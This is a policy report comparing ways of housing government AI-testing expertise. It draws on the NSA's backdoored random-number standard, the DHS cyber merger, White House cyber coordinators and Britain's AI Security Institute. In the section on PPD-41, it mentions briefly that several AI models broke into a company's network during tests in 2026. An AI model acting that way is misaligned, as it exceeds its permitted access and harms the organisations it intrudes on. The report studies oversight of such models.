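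The real generator uses one coordinate of each point and drops 16 bits of the output, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

In practice, nobody else can calculate d from P and Q or tell whether somebody has kept it. A designer can remove the suspicion by generating the constants with a public method that prevents them from choosing d first. The NSA supplied constants without such a method.

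NIST had a chance to catch this. In 2004 John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, asked a colleague working on a related industry standard where Q had come from. The colleague replied that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating it more openly and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. The emails, which NIST released ten years later, show that at least one person there had the skill to ask the right question, but NIST published the constants without a satisfactory answer.

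In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly showed how the trapdoor could work. They did not accuse the NSA of having the secret number needed to use it. NIST kept the generator in the standard, which described how to generate new constants but still included the NSA's constants as an option.

### The disclosures and the review

In September 2013, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The documents described a programme that spent about $250 million a year to make commercial encryption easier for the NSA to break. One of its aims was to influence standards. The *Times* reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had built a weakness into the 2006 standard.

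The published documents did not include d, and nobody has publicly proved that the NSA used it to read messages. But an account based on the agency's own papers, a generator with exactly this kind of weakness, and constants of unexplained origin together make a strong case. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

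NIST advised people to stop using the generator within days of the September reports and later removed it from the standard. It also asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how it developed cryptographic standards. The committee consulted seven experts, including RSA co-inventor Ron Rivest and the cryptographer Bart Preneel.

In its July 2014 report, the committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and make more use of academic experts and open competitions. It accepted that NIST would sometimes need the NSA's advice and did not recommend ending contact between the agencies, but it wanted NIST to be able to assess that advice and reject it. The committee also asked NIST to review its legal duty to consult the NSA and seek changes where this hindered independent work.

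### Was the NSA's skill indispensable?

Kammer's case for relying on the NSA was strong when he first made it. In the 1970s few people outside intelligence agencies could have strengthened DES, and in 1988 a standards office of 17 people could not have replaced the NSA's codebreakers. But his case weakened as academic cryptography grew. By 2000 NIST could choose a cipher with the NSA as one adviser among many.

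The opposite reading is that NIST's legal control was nominal because it lacked the skill to use it. The signature standard supports this reading, and the generator partly does. But NIST's security staff had roughly doubled by 1989, when it signed the memorandum that gave the NSA so much influence. Kelsey's question also suggests that hiring another skilled cryptographer might not have been enough. NIST needed a rule against publishing any constant whose origin nobody would explain, and such a rule would have required almost no resources.

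The NSA's skill was therefore valuable, and for a time irreplaceable, but it did not make the agency safe to defer to. The NSA wanted American systems to be secure and also wanted to read other people's messages. Its skill in cryptography helped it do both, so NIST could not tell from that skill which aim lay behind a particular piece of advice.

The same difficulty could arise with AI models that find software flaws, because the NSA might want to use some of those flaws itself. CAISI is about the size of NIST's security team in 1989, but its legal position is weaker. The 1987 act let NIST decide and made the NSA its adviser, and the June 2026 order roughly reverses those roles.

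## What happened when cyber defence moved into Homeland Security?

In 2003 the US government gathered small cyber offices from five parts of government into the new Department of Homeland Security. Many of the experts didn't come with them, and the combined operation took more than 15 years to become an agency with its own name and mission. The episode is a useful guide to what might happen if the government moved CAISI or rebuilt its work elsewhere.

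### The offices that moved

Congress passed the Homeland Security Act in November 2002, 14 months after the September 11 attacks. The act created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and put the cyber offices in its Information Analysis and Infrastructure Protection directorate, which also analysed terrorist threats and protected physical sites such as chemical plants.

The case for combining the offices was sensible. The FBI and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, each had a centre that collected reports of cyberattacks and issued warnings. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Dacey (2002) told Congress on GAO's behalf that a merger could end this duplication and give companies a single point of contact. He also warned that the new department would have trouble joining the offices' different computer systems.

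The president originally proposed moving NIST's Computer Security Division, which had just run the AES competition, to Homeland Security. Congress left it at NIST and moved the offices below. The staffing figures come from GAO's *Transfer of Budgetary Resources to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS)* (2004) and are in full-time equivalents, where one is a person working full time for a year.

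| Office | Previous home | Work | Full-time equivalents moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Infrastructure Protection Center | FBI | Assessing threats and issuing warnings | 307 |
| National Communications System | Defense | Keeping government communications working in emergencies | 92 |
| Critical Infrastructure Assurance Office | Commerce | Coordinating a national protection plan | 35 (50 by Commerce's count) |
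| Federal Computer Incident Response Center | General Services Administration | Helping civilian agencies deal with attacks | 25 |
| National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, and the energy security programme | Energy | Modelling how failures spread, and protecting energy supplies | Part of 101 |

The first four offices brought 459 full-time-equivalent staff. Energy brought another 101, but some of them worked on other subjects, such as nuclear security, so the total for cyber and infrastructure was between 459 and 560. DHS as a whole received almost 182,000, so cyber and infrastructure protection made up about 0.3% of a department that also had to guard the coast, screen airline passengers and enforce immigration law.

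### Budgeted posts and actual people

Those figures show what the old agencies gave up in their budgets, but far fewer people moved to the new directorate. The FBI kept at least a third of its centre's computer crime analysts, and other employees of the centre found new jobs in the bureau. InternetNews' *Help Wanted* estimated that the directorate got at most half of the centre's employees.

The directorate also had trouble finding leaders. Krebs (2003) reported in *White House Finds Homeland Security Jobs a Tough Sell* that three of its top posts were empty two days before the offices moved on March 1, 2003. James Clapper, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had turned down the job of running the directorate, according to OODA Loop (2003).

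A year later the directorate had hired 279 of the 729 full-time staff it was authorised to employ. Government Executive's *Homeland Security agency grapples with staffing shortage* (2004) reported these figures from testimony by the directorate's head, Frank Libutti. The 279 included staff who worked on terrorism and physical security, yet they were fewer than the 459 full-time equivalents that the first four offices were supposed to have brought. GAO's figures were budget estimates, and some of the posts went to other parts of DHS, but these differences are too small to explain the whole gap.

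Libutti blamed the staffing gap on competition from companies and other agencies, and on security clearances that could take up to 18 months. The directorate filled the gap with more than 600 contractors and 161 employees on loan, mostly from the Defense Department and the NSA. Libutti insisted the directorate was functioning. It had issued 83 alerts or threat updates in its first year, but had assessed only 17 chemical facilities and planned to assess about 360 the following year.

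Libutti hoped to hire 40 people a month. At that rate, filling 450 posts would take more than 11 months even if nobody left.

### GAO's 13 duties

In June 2003 DHS set up a National Cyber Security Division inside the directorate. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2005) compared the department's work with 13 cyber duties that GAO had found in law and policy, ranging from writing a national protection plan to warning of attacks and training specialists. DHS had started work on many of them but had fully met none.

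GAO's test was demanding, since nobody could finish a job like "reduce cyber threats" in two years. But DHS could reasonably have produced a national assessment of cyber threats and weaknesses by then, and a plan for restoring the internet's key functions after a major failure, and it had neither. It did have a new emergency response team (US-CERT) and a forum where federal security officials could share information.

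GAO's explanation for the slow progress included several problems that came from DHS itself:

- In the year before the review, the cyber division lost its director and a deputy director. The directorate above it lost its head, and one of that official's senior deputies also left.
- The division ranked too low to make commitments on the department's behalf. DHS took almost a year to reply formally to some industry recommendations, although staff had drafted the replies within months.
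- Some good candidates gave up because hiring took so long. Key contractors worked without pay while they waited for DHS to renew their contracts, and one supplier refused service because the department had repeatedly failed to pay.

DHS agreed that much remained to be done but rejected GAO's call for a prioritised plan to fix these problems, saying it already had one. GAO replied that the department's plan did nothing to stabilise the division or give it more authority.

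The turnover had started by October 2004, when Amit Yoran, the division's first permanent director, resigned after about a year. In July 2005 DHS announced a higher-ranking cyber post, an assistant secretary, in response to complaints about the division's low status. A year later DHS still had no candidate, according to The Vindicator's *Top tech position remains unfilled* (2006). GAO reviewed US-CERT again in *DHS's Cyber Analysis and Warning*, using 2007 data, and found that the team did some but not all of what good analysis, warning and response required.

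### Beckstrom's resignation

In 2008 President Bush created another office in DHS, the National Cybersecurity Center, to coordinate the government's main cyber operations centres. Rod Beckstrom, a technology entrepreneur, became its first director. He resigned in March 2009 after a year in the post.

Beckstrom complained in his resignation letter that his centre had received only five weeks of funding in the past year, which he blamed on obstruction within DHS and by the White House budget office. He also wrote that the NSA "effectively controls" the department's cyber work through the employees it lent, the technology it supplied and a proposal to move DHS cyber offices to an NSA site at Fort Meade, Maryland. He thought that intelligence work had a different culture from network defence, and that it was a danger to democracy to let one organisation handle all of the government's top-level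 network security and monitoring.

Beckstrom had an interest in blaming others for his centre's weakness, but the staffing figures partly support him. DHS had relied on borrowed NSA employees since at least 2004, when it couldn't fill its own posts. Lending DHS the skilled people it lacked was enough to make the NSA influential, even without a deliberate plan.

Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, took the opposite view. A few weeks earlier he had told Congress that the NSA had the government's greatest store of cyber talent and should do more, though he acknowledged that many Americans distrusted it. Blair was probably right about the talent, but borrowing it from the NSA year after year gave DHS less reason to build its own.

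### Can a merger weaken older duties?

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, give a political explanation for why the new department was so large and awkward. They argue that a crisis lets a president reorganise agencies in ways Congress would normally resist, and that presidents do so partly to gain more control over work that has little to do with the crisis. They see the same motive in Franklin Roosevelt's Federal Security Agency and Jimmy Carter's Energy Department.

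The argument about weaker duties depends on the agency getting new work without new money. Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors who check ships for safety and pollution. A president moves it into a security department and adds counterterrorism work that needs 30 inspectors, but doesn't increase its budget, so only 70 are left for the old work. The president has cut regulation by 30% without asking Congress to repeal any rules, and the cut is hard to oppose because the other 30 inspectors are now fighting terrorism.

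When the Coast Guard moved into DHS, it brought about 43,500 full-time-equivalent staff and older duties that included maritime safety, environmental protection and rescue. Cuéllar, in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, found that budget pressure, new missions and the reorganisation itself were constraining its regulatory work. Legislators from both parties had predicted this and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department.

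Cuéllar helped develop the theory, so his verdict is not an independent test of it. GAO reviews from 2003 and 2004 found that Coast Guard ships, boats and aircraft were spending many more hours on port security than before September 11, and fewer on several older tasks, including search and rescue. This fits the theory, but the biggest shift came immediately after the attacks, when the Coast Guard was still in the Transportation Department. Its measured results on older tasks also held up better than the hours did, and the 2002 act forbade significant cuts to its ability to do them.

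So the Coast Guard's experience supports half of the argument. New duties did draw effort away from old ones, but this began before the merger, and the clause may have limited the harm afterwards. An agency can be overloaded without being moved, so CAISI's existing tests would suffer in the same way if it stayed at Commerce and received a large new task without more staff.

Cyber defence was one of the older duties that the new department could neglect. State officials told GAO in 2005 that DHS treated cybersecurity as secondary to physical security and had offered states only limited grants for it. These priorities were likely from the start, because the department was founded in response to the September 11 attacks.

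### What improved

DHS did get better at cyber defence, mostly through changes that came long after the merger.

In September 2010 DHS signed an agreement with the Pentagon to share staff. DHS would send a senior official and a team to the NSA at Fort Meade, including people from its privacy and legal offices. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command would send teams to the DHS operations centre. Neither department gained any legal power over the other. The NSA had been lending people to DHS for years, but now DHS also had people inside the NSA, where they could see what the agency was planning and object. There is little public evidence of how well this worked.

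In December 2014, Congress let DHS issue binding directives, which could order civilian agencies to fix specific security problems. Before that, DHS depended heavily on their cooperation. In April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, DHS had to get permission from individual agencies before it could scan their systems.

The first directive, in 2015, gave agencies 30 days to repair critical flaws that DHS found in their internet-facing systems. GAO later found that agencies had repaired roughly 2,500 of 3,600 such flaws (about 70%) on time over about four years. That was far from full compliance, but a large improvement on having no common deadline. In 2017 DHS used the same power to make agencies remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky.

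The department's tools were improving too. FCW (2016) described a monitoring programme that automatically collected data from agencies' networks and ranked the most serious problems for their managers. Together, the tools and the orders let DHS find flaws and require fixes.

In November 2018 Congress turned the directorate that handled cyber defence at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The directorate's old name, the National Protection and Programs Directorate, gave outsiders little idea of what it did. DHS had spent about two years planning a reorganisation that would have kept the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings, as one of the directorate's three main parts. The 2018 law instead allowed the Service to move elsewhere, and it left the following year.

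The law gave CISA few new powers. The law's main benefits were a clearer mission, a recognisable name and a director who ranked alongside the heads of other DHS agencies. These changes addressed two of GAO's complaints from 2005, that the cyber office ranked too low and that companies didn't know what it was for.

CISA still missed some serious attacks. Russian intelligence broke into several federal agencies through software from the company SolarWinds, and CISA failed to detect it for months before the security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020. CISA used its legal authority effectively once the breach was public, ordering civilian agencies within hours to disconnect the affected products.

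### CISA since 2025

CISA lost roughly 1,000 employees, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of Trump's second term, according to *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025). It must therefore have started with a little over 3,000 people. Some employees were laid off, and others took buyouts or resigned.

The people who left included David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware attacks. In August 2026 a group of Democratic representatives asked GAO to study the damage. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that they were concerned about how little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge. As members of the opposition, the representatives have a reason to stress the harm, but the staffing losses are not in dispute.

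Senior posts have been unstable too. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reported in June that CISA had had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025 and that the administration had forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. CISA's infrastructure security chief moved to ONCD the same month (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*). Nick Andersen, the third acting director, was still running the agency in September.

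Andersen has been trying to rebuild CISA. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance in September, and that operational teams and regional offices had priority. If all of them joined and nobody else left, they would replace about a quarter of the people CISA had lost. Meanwhile, the White House had proposed cutting another $700 million from the agency's budget.

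The agency's workload has grown in the meantime. Besides its part in the classified AI test, the June 2026 order gives CISA several jobs, which Horizon summarises:

- issuing binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems
- providing agencies with defensive tools that use AI
- helping states, local governments and infrastructure operators get security tools, in some cases including covered frontier models
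- advising the Treasury on its clearinghouse for software flaws.

Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that CISA was also finishing a regulation on incident reporting and setting up a new structure for working with industry. The Brennan Center pointed out that the June order didn't explain how CISA would staff its AI work. Most of that work suits an agency that already deals with thousands of organisations and can give orders to civilian ones. Helping to design a test for frontier models takes different skills, and nothing in CISA's record shows that it has many people with them.

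### Was the merger to blame?

The merger caused some of the early trouble. If the FBI's centre had stayed where it was, the FBI would have had no reason to hold back analysts, and the cyber offices would not have depended on a new department that couldn't pay its suppliers on time. But some of the vacancies were in posts that the old offices had never had. DHS also had trouble keeping leaders in areas other than cyber. At a hearing more than three years after the merger, the House Committee on Homeland Security was still asking why senior officials across the department left so quickly.

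A shortage of money explains less of the early staffing problem than one might expect. The directorate asked for $864 million for 2005, $30.2 million more than the year before, according to the House Select Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *Department of Homeland Security’s Information Analysis and Infrastructure Protection Budget Proposal* (2005). It had permission to hire hundreds of people but couldn't fill the positions. Beckstrom's centre, by contrast, was severely underfunded, if his account is right. A small office can get almost nothing even when the total budget looks adequate, which is a good reason to give a unit like CAISI its own budget line.

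Legal power later made a large difference. DHS had broadly the same cyber mission in 2013 as in 2015, but in 2015 it could order an agency to fix a flaw. Congress could have given that power to the General Services Administration's centre in 2002 without moving its staff, though with only 25 people the centre would have struggled to use it.

The losses since 2025 happened because the administration wanted CISA smaller, not because of a merger. The agency lost nearly a third of its staff in a few months, despite having a statute, a name, a clear mission and 22 years in the same department. Trump had a long-standing grievance against it, and in November 2020 had fired its first director, Chris Krebs, for publicly contradicting his claims of election fraud. The 2018 act made it hard for a president to abolish CISA, but didn't prevent deep staff cuts.

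None of this can show what would have happened if the offices had stayed where they were. The nearest comparison is the NIST division that Congress left out of the move, but it isn't a close one, because that division wrote standards rather than responding to attacks. It avoided the upheaval of 2003 but approved the NSA's flawed random-number generator in 2006.

For AI testing, the delays are the most worrying part. A year after the merger, most of the directorate's posts were still empty, and DHS waited almost 12 years for the power to give binding orders. An AI testing unit can't wait that long to become useful. Anyone who wants to move CAISI should therefore settle before the transfer date which named employees have agreed to come, who will process their clearances, and what the new office will be allowed to do on its first day.

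## Can a White House coordinator settle disputes between agencies?

A president can leave experts in their current agencies and ask someone in the White House to settle disputes between those agencies. American presidents have tried this with cybersecurity since 1998. Their coordinators could assign work and bring agencies together, but none could make a department change its plans or spending without the president's backing.

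### From Clinton's coordinator to Obama's

President Clinton created the first post in May 1998 through the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), on protecting power grids, banks, telephone networks and other essential systems. The national coordinator would chair a group of senior officials from the departments but, in the directive's words, "will not direct Departments and Agencies". Richard Clarke got the job and kept it when George W. Bush became president. In October 2001 Bush made him special adviser for cyberspace security, as Nextgov's *Cybersecurity point man appointed* (2001) reported.

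The White House's *Executive Order 13231* (2001) put the adviser in charge of a board of 25 senior officials or their stand-ins, with ten standing committees. Route Fifty's *Bush establishes cybersecurity board* (2001) called this a "huge administrative apparatus". But the order did not change any department's existing powers. The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, remained responsible for security policy across most civilian agencies. Clarke could recommend a policy, but someone else had to impose it.

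Bush abolished the post after 16 months. The White House's *Executive Order 13286* (2003) rewrote the 2001 order to leave out the board and its chair. The board's deputy chief of staff expected the adviser's role to move to the newly created DHS, according to Government Executive's *Elimination of cybersecurity board concerns tech industry* (2003). InternetNews' *U.S. Cybersecurity Chief Resigns* reported that Clarke, who had just left the White House, refused to run the department's cyber office because too many layers would separate him from the secretary. Clarke's deputy, Howard Schmidt, left for eBay that May.

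For the next six years the White House had no equivalent post. In January 2008 Bush told DHS to lead and coordinate national cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*.

Sources disagree about who created the White House cybersecurity coordinator. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, writes that Bush designated one and Obama continued the arrangement. But in a speech on May 29, 2009 (transcribed by American Rhetoric), Obama complained that "no single official oversees cybersecurity policy" and announced that he was creating the coordinator's office. The title therefore began under Obama, although the job goes back to Clinton. Part of the confusion may come from the title of Melissa Hathaway, who appeared at a closed hearing on Bush's 2008 directive as "Cyber Coordination Executive", a post in the office of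 the Director of National Intelligence, outside the White House.

Obama promised the cyber coordinator "regular access to me", then took almost seven months to fill the post. *White House picks new cyber coordinator* (Baldor, 2009) reports that several people turned it down before Schmidt accepted. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, had recommended a higher-ranking official with a new office to oversee the agencies. Obama instead gave the post a lower rank and put it inside the existing national security staff.

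By October 2010, according to GAO, the government had fully carried out only two of the 24 recommendations in Obama's cyber review, and one of those was to appoint the coordinator. It had partly carried out the other 22. Schmidt had been in the job for only ten months, so this is weak evidence of what a coordinator could achieve in the long run.

### Who should lead?

The slow progress led to a debate about whether a department should take charge instead. In about 2012, Newmeyer compared the main options in *Who Should Lead U.S. Cybersecurity Efforts?* He taught at the Pentagon's National Defense University but didn't want the Pentagon to lead.

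A White House coordinator would have access to the president but no regulatory power or control over budgets. Congress would also have trouble questioning an official the Senate hadn't confirmed. Newmeyer pointed out that a similar post for drug policy had limited success.

DHS could regulate and already worked with the companies that own most networks. But it couldn't compel other departments to follow its decisions, and more than 80 congressional committees shared oversight of it. It was also short of specialists, and it planned to increase its cyber staff by half, to 400, while the government had frozen salaries.

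The Pentagon had the NSA's experts, but it had little experience regulating companies, and the law limits what the military can do inside the United States. Newmeyer thought putting the military in charge of civilian systems "would not be politically viable". He suspected a new department might work best, but that Congress would create one only after a shock like the September 11 attacks.

Newmeyer recommended a Senate-confirmed director with a five-year term. Departments would need the director's approval to move cybersecurity money to other uses, and DHS would get the legal power to give orders to civilian agencies.

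His own evidence casts doubt on how much budget power would achieve. In 2007 OMB began a programme to reduce the number of connections between government networks and the internet. Two years later, none of the 23 participating agencies had fully complied. Full compliance is a strict test, but OMB has more influence over agencies' budgets than any cyber coordinator has had.

The other half of the proposal has fared better since then. Agencies repaired most critical flaws on time once DHS could give them binding orders. Congress created a cyber director in 2021 without the budget power that Newmeyer wanted, so nobody has tried the full proposal.

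### Dividing an incident by function

Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), issued in 2016, tried to prevent one kind of dispute by assigning roles before an attack. The Cipher Brief's *Keeping the Role of the White House Cyber Security Coordinator in Perspective* describes the division:

- DHS leads "asset response", which means helping the victim to protect and repair its systems.
- The FBI leads "threat response", which means investigating the attacker.
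- The Director of National Intelligence's office provides intelligence about the threat.

The organisation under attack remains responsible for the effects on its own customers and staff. A group led by the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, coordinates the agencies.

Suppose criminals lock a hospital's computers. DHS may want the hospital to wipe the machines and get them running again, while the FBI may want to preserve them as evidence. Under PPD-41, both agencies know their jobs and can start immediately, but they still need somebody to decide which job takes priority when the two conflict.

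The Cipher Brief's column credits the directive with protecting the US government from WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in at least 150 countries. DHS's operations centre led the American response. But the evidence for the directive's effect is weak. The column was defending the later abolition of the coordinator, and it wrongly dates the 2017 attack to 2016. It also doesn't consider other explanations. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, and a British researcher triggered a hidden switch that stopped much of the spread on the first day.

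In this example, according to the column, the White House coordinator did not lead the response. DHS had an operations centre with its own staff and contacts around the world, which no White House adviser could have assembled at short notice.

Under PPD-41, if an AI model breaks into a company's network during a test, as several did in 2026, the FBI can investigate and DHS can help the company. But the directive doesn't give any agency the job of examining the model to find out why it broke in and whether it would do so again.

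### What happened without a coordinator

In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, abolished the coordinator's post. The Cipher Brief's column offers a reasonable defence of this decision. Most departments' technology chiefs didn't report directly to the secretary or control enough money to carry out their plans. Giving them more power might improve security more than a prominent figure in the White House would.

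But somebody still had to track the whole effort. GAO's *Clarity of Leadership Urgently Needed to Fully Implement the National Strategy* (2020) examined the plan for carrying out Trump's 2018 cyber strategy. The plan contained 191 activities, but it set no goals or timelines for 46 of them and gave no information about resources for 160. NSC staff were supposed to keep either direct oversight of or a "significant interest" in 88 of the activities, but they couldn't tell GAO what "significant interest" meant.

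NSC staff told GAO that a senior director now did the coordinator's work, but didn't describe the duties. The agencies judged their own progress and could leave an activity out of their reports if they decided it was ongoing and had no specific goals. GAO concluded that it was unclear who could hold the agencies to account, and suggested that Congress create a White House post with enough authority, for example over budgets.

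GAO didn't compare the plan with earlier ones, so its review can't show that the abolition caused these faults. Obama's coordinator had also left many recommendations unfinished. GAO did establish that nobody outside the NSC could tell which official was responsible for the plan.

### The National Cyber Director

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to propose a new cyber strategy, recommended in March 2020 that the White House have a Senate-confirmed cyber director. Congress followed this advice in January 2021 and created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), so a president can no longer abolish the post just by rewriting an order.

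Costello and Montgomery (2021), who had both worked for the commission, wrote in *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work* that the director had many duties but "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president". Congress did this on purpose, because it usually lets presidents decide how to use their advisers. The director's influence would therefore depend on being close to the president and having the president's confidence.

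The director reviews agencies' cyber budgets, recommends changes and prepares plans for responding to attacks, but has no role in coordinating offensive or intelligence operations. CISA runs daily operations. Costello and Montgomery hoped the director would help CISA when other departments ignored it.

The table compares ONCD with the three earlier posts.

| Post | Staff | Access to the president | Role in agencies' budgets |
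|---|---|---|---|
| National coordinator, 1998 | Planning staff on loan from agencies, later based at Commerce | Through the national security adviser | Gives advice |
| Special adviser, 2001 | White House staff, plus people on loan | Through the national security and homeland security advisers | Board makes recommendations to OMB |
| Cybersecurity coordinator, 2009 | An office within the national security staff | Promise of regular access | Works with OMB to match budgets to priorities |
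| National Cyber Director, 2021 | Up to 75 people at first | Principal adviser by law, but access depends on the president | Reviews budgets, but can't realign them |

Staffing and legal protection improved over time, but control over money hardly changed. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020), a web page that GAO later updated, records a first budget request of $15 million for ONCD. By 2026, according to Frazier, Trump's budget proposal kept 85 posts but cut $3 million. Horizon counted only a few dozen staff in its guide that year, so some posts may have been empty.

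ONCD also had a rival from the start, because President Biden had just created a deputy national security adviser for cyber, who would lead on strategy while the director concentrated on carrying it out. DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, noted that Biden's first cybersecurity order put off defining the director's role until the office was running. Costello and Montgomery expected the two officials to share responsibility for the group that coordinates responses under PPD-41, although the director's supporters had wanted to give it to the director. The director's work therefore had to be coordinated with that of another White House official, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy later proposed that one senior official work for both offices.

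A post created by law can also sit vacant. The first National Cyber Director, Chris Inglis, left in February 2023, and five months later an acting official was still doing the job. GAO warned that a key role in coordinating agencies was unfilled.

Even the office's supporters have been disappointed. Montgomery and Fixler (2025) thought ONCD was uniquely placed to prepare the government for a major attack, but they conceded that it "has not performed up to expectations", particularly in making cyber policy coherent, as Mitchell (2025) reported. Montgomery had been the commission's executive director, so he had little reason to exaggerate the office's failings.

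Ma and Montgomery (2025) found in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* that ONCD was good at bringing agencies together but couldn't enforce decisions or align cyber spending across departments. They wanted Trump to give it formal authority to convene civilian agencies and review their cyber budgets, and to make it responsible for reconciling conflicting regulations. They also wanted ONCD to lead a rewrite of PPD-41.

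The AI dispute of 2026 tested the office's access to the president. Frazier reports that neither the director, Sean Cairncross, nor Treasury Secretary Bessent knew in advance that Trump would cancel the May signing ceremony. A former adviser's phone call had more effect on the decision than Cairncross, whose job was to coordinate cyber policy.

Costello and Montgomery had also warned that an office of 75 people couldn't run a full industry relations programme, and that competing with other agencies' programmes would frustrate companies. ONCD's separate talks with AI developers in 2026 risked causing that frustration.

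### Would the trade representative be a better model?

As a remedy, Frazier proposes rewriting ONCD's law to resemble the one for the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements for the president. The State Department led those negotiations until Congress decided that diplomatic concerns influenced them too much and, in 1962, created a special trade representative in the president's office. The post then gained money and legal authority, and by the end of the 1970s the law gave the representative "primary responsibility" for developing and coordinating trade policy.

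Frazier wants similar wording for the cyber director, plus "lead responsibility" for responding to new cyber risks. He would also give ONCD authority over agencies' cyber investments and let it check that their regulations don't conflict. In the meantime, he thinks the president should give the office more money for technical experts, partly because Cairncross told the Senate that he had no technical background in cyber.

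The comparison works best for negotiations. A foreign government needs to know who speaks for the United States, and so does an AI company deciding whom to let into its systems. In 2026 CAISI, ONCD and the NSC were all talking to developers, and a law could have clarified which of them spoke for the government.

The comparison is weaker for most other work. The trade representative's office does the negotiating itself, and an agreement is a visible result of its work. A cyber director depends on other departments to fix their own networks, and new wording wouldn't make them do it.

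The wording doesn't guarantee influence in trade either. Costello and Montgomery list the trade representative among the officials whose effectiveness depends on the president's confidence. In 2025 Bessent led the American side in the main trade talks with China, although the law gave primary responsibility for trade policy to the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who also took part. A cyber director with the same legal title could lose the lead in the same way.

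The government also keeps much of its technical analysis of trade separate from its negotiators. Economists at the International Trade Commission, an independent agency, estimate how a proposed agreement would affect the economy. The closest equivalent in AI would be a coordinator who deals with companies and a separate laboratory that tests their models.

### What a coordinator can do

A coordinator can assign roles, preferably before a crisis. PPD-41 shows that a short document dividing work among agencies can last through several changes of president. For AI, a similar document could name the agency that tests a model after an incident, the agency that contacts the developer and the official who decides what to do next. Writing it would take a few people who know the agencies well and wouldn't require a laboratory.

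Settling disputes is harder. Suppose CAISI reports that a new model can break into a well-defended network, and the NSA reports that it can't. A coordinator can find out whether the agencies tested the same version, make them exchange transcripts and set a deadline for a joint answer. If the agencies are really arguing about who briefs the president, the coordinator can decide that too, as long as the president supports the decision.

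The coordinator can't tell whether CAISI's simulated network was too easy or the NSA stopped its test too soon. To find out, someone has to read the transcripts and rerun the test. A few experts in the coordinator's office could explain the disagreement and ask better questions, but they would still need a team with computing power and access to the model.

A coordinator can spot a mismatch between an agency's budget and its work, such as a large new task for an agency with 30 staff, but OMB and Congress would still have to provide the money. Under Newmeyer's proposal, the director could at least stop a department from spending its testing money on something else. That power might help CAISI more than another review of its budget.

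ONCD has nearly three times as many posts as CAISI has staff, and firmer legal protection, so it could in principle become the testing office itself. But a test programme needs people who stay long enough to replace tests that are no longer useful and remember why earlier results were wrong. White House cyber posts have a poor record of continuity. Presidents or their advisers abolished them in 2003 and 2018, and the posts stood empty for months in 2009 and 2023. When Bush dissolved the board in 2003, the White House planned to move the board's operational work to DHS, which couldn't fill its own posts. Testers in a White House office would face the same risk whenever a president reorganised the staff.

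## How do Britain and the European Union house their AI expertise?

Britain has a large team of AI testers but no legal power over companies, while the European Union has that power but far fewer testers. Some American officials want an intelligence agency to run a public-facing body for AI. The closest foreign example is Britain's cyber defence centre, which is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency.

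### The AI Security Institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak founded Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’*.

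A week before the break-up, DSIT (2026) reported that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models. DSIT had allocated it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's.

Ordinary civil-service salaries wouldn't attract many of these people, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a technical allowance. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists pay of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base pay of £74,605. Even so, many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some called the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay long.

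Staffing rules also cause problems. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. Practices meant to make hiring fair, such as hiding candidates' names, can make rare skills harder to spot. Slow and restrictive security clearance can stop experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified meetings. AISI has piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep the interviews and oversight. It also recruits from abroad, and an American, Xander Davies, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards.

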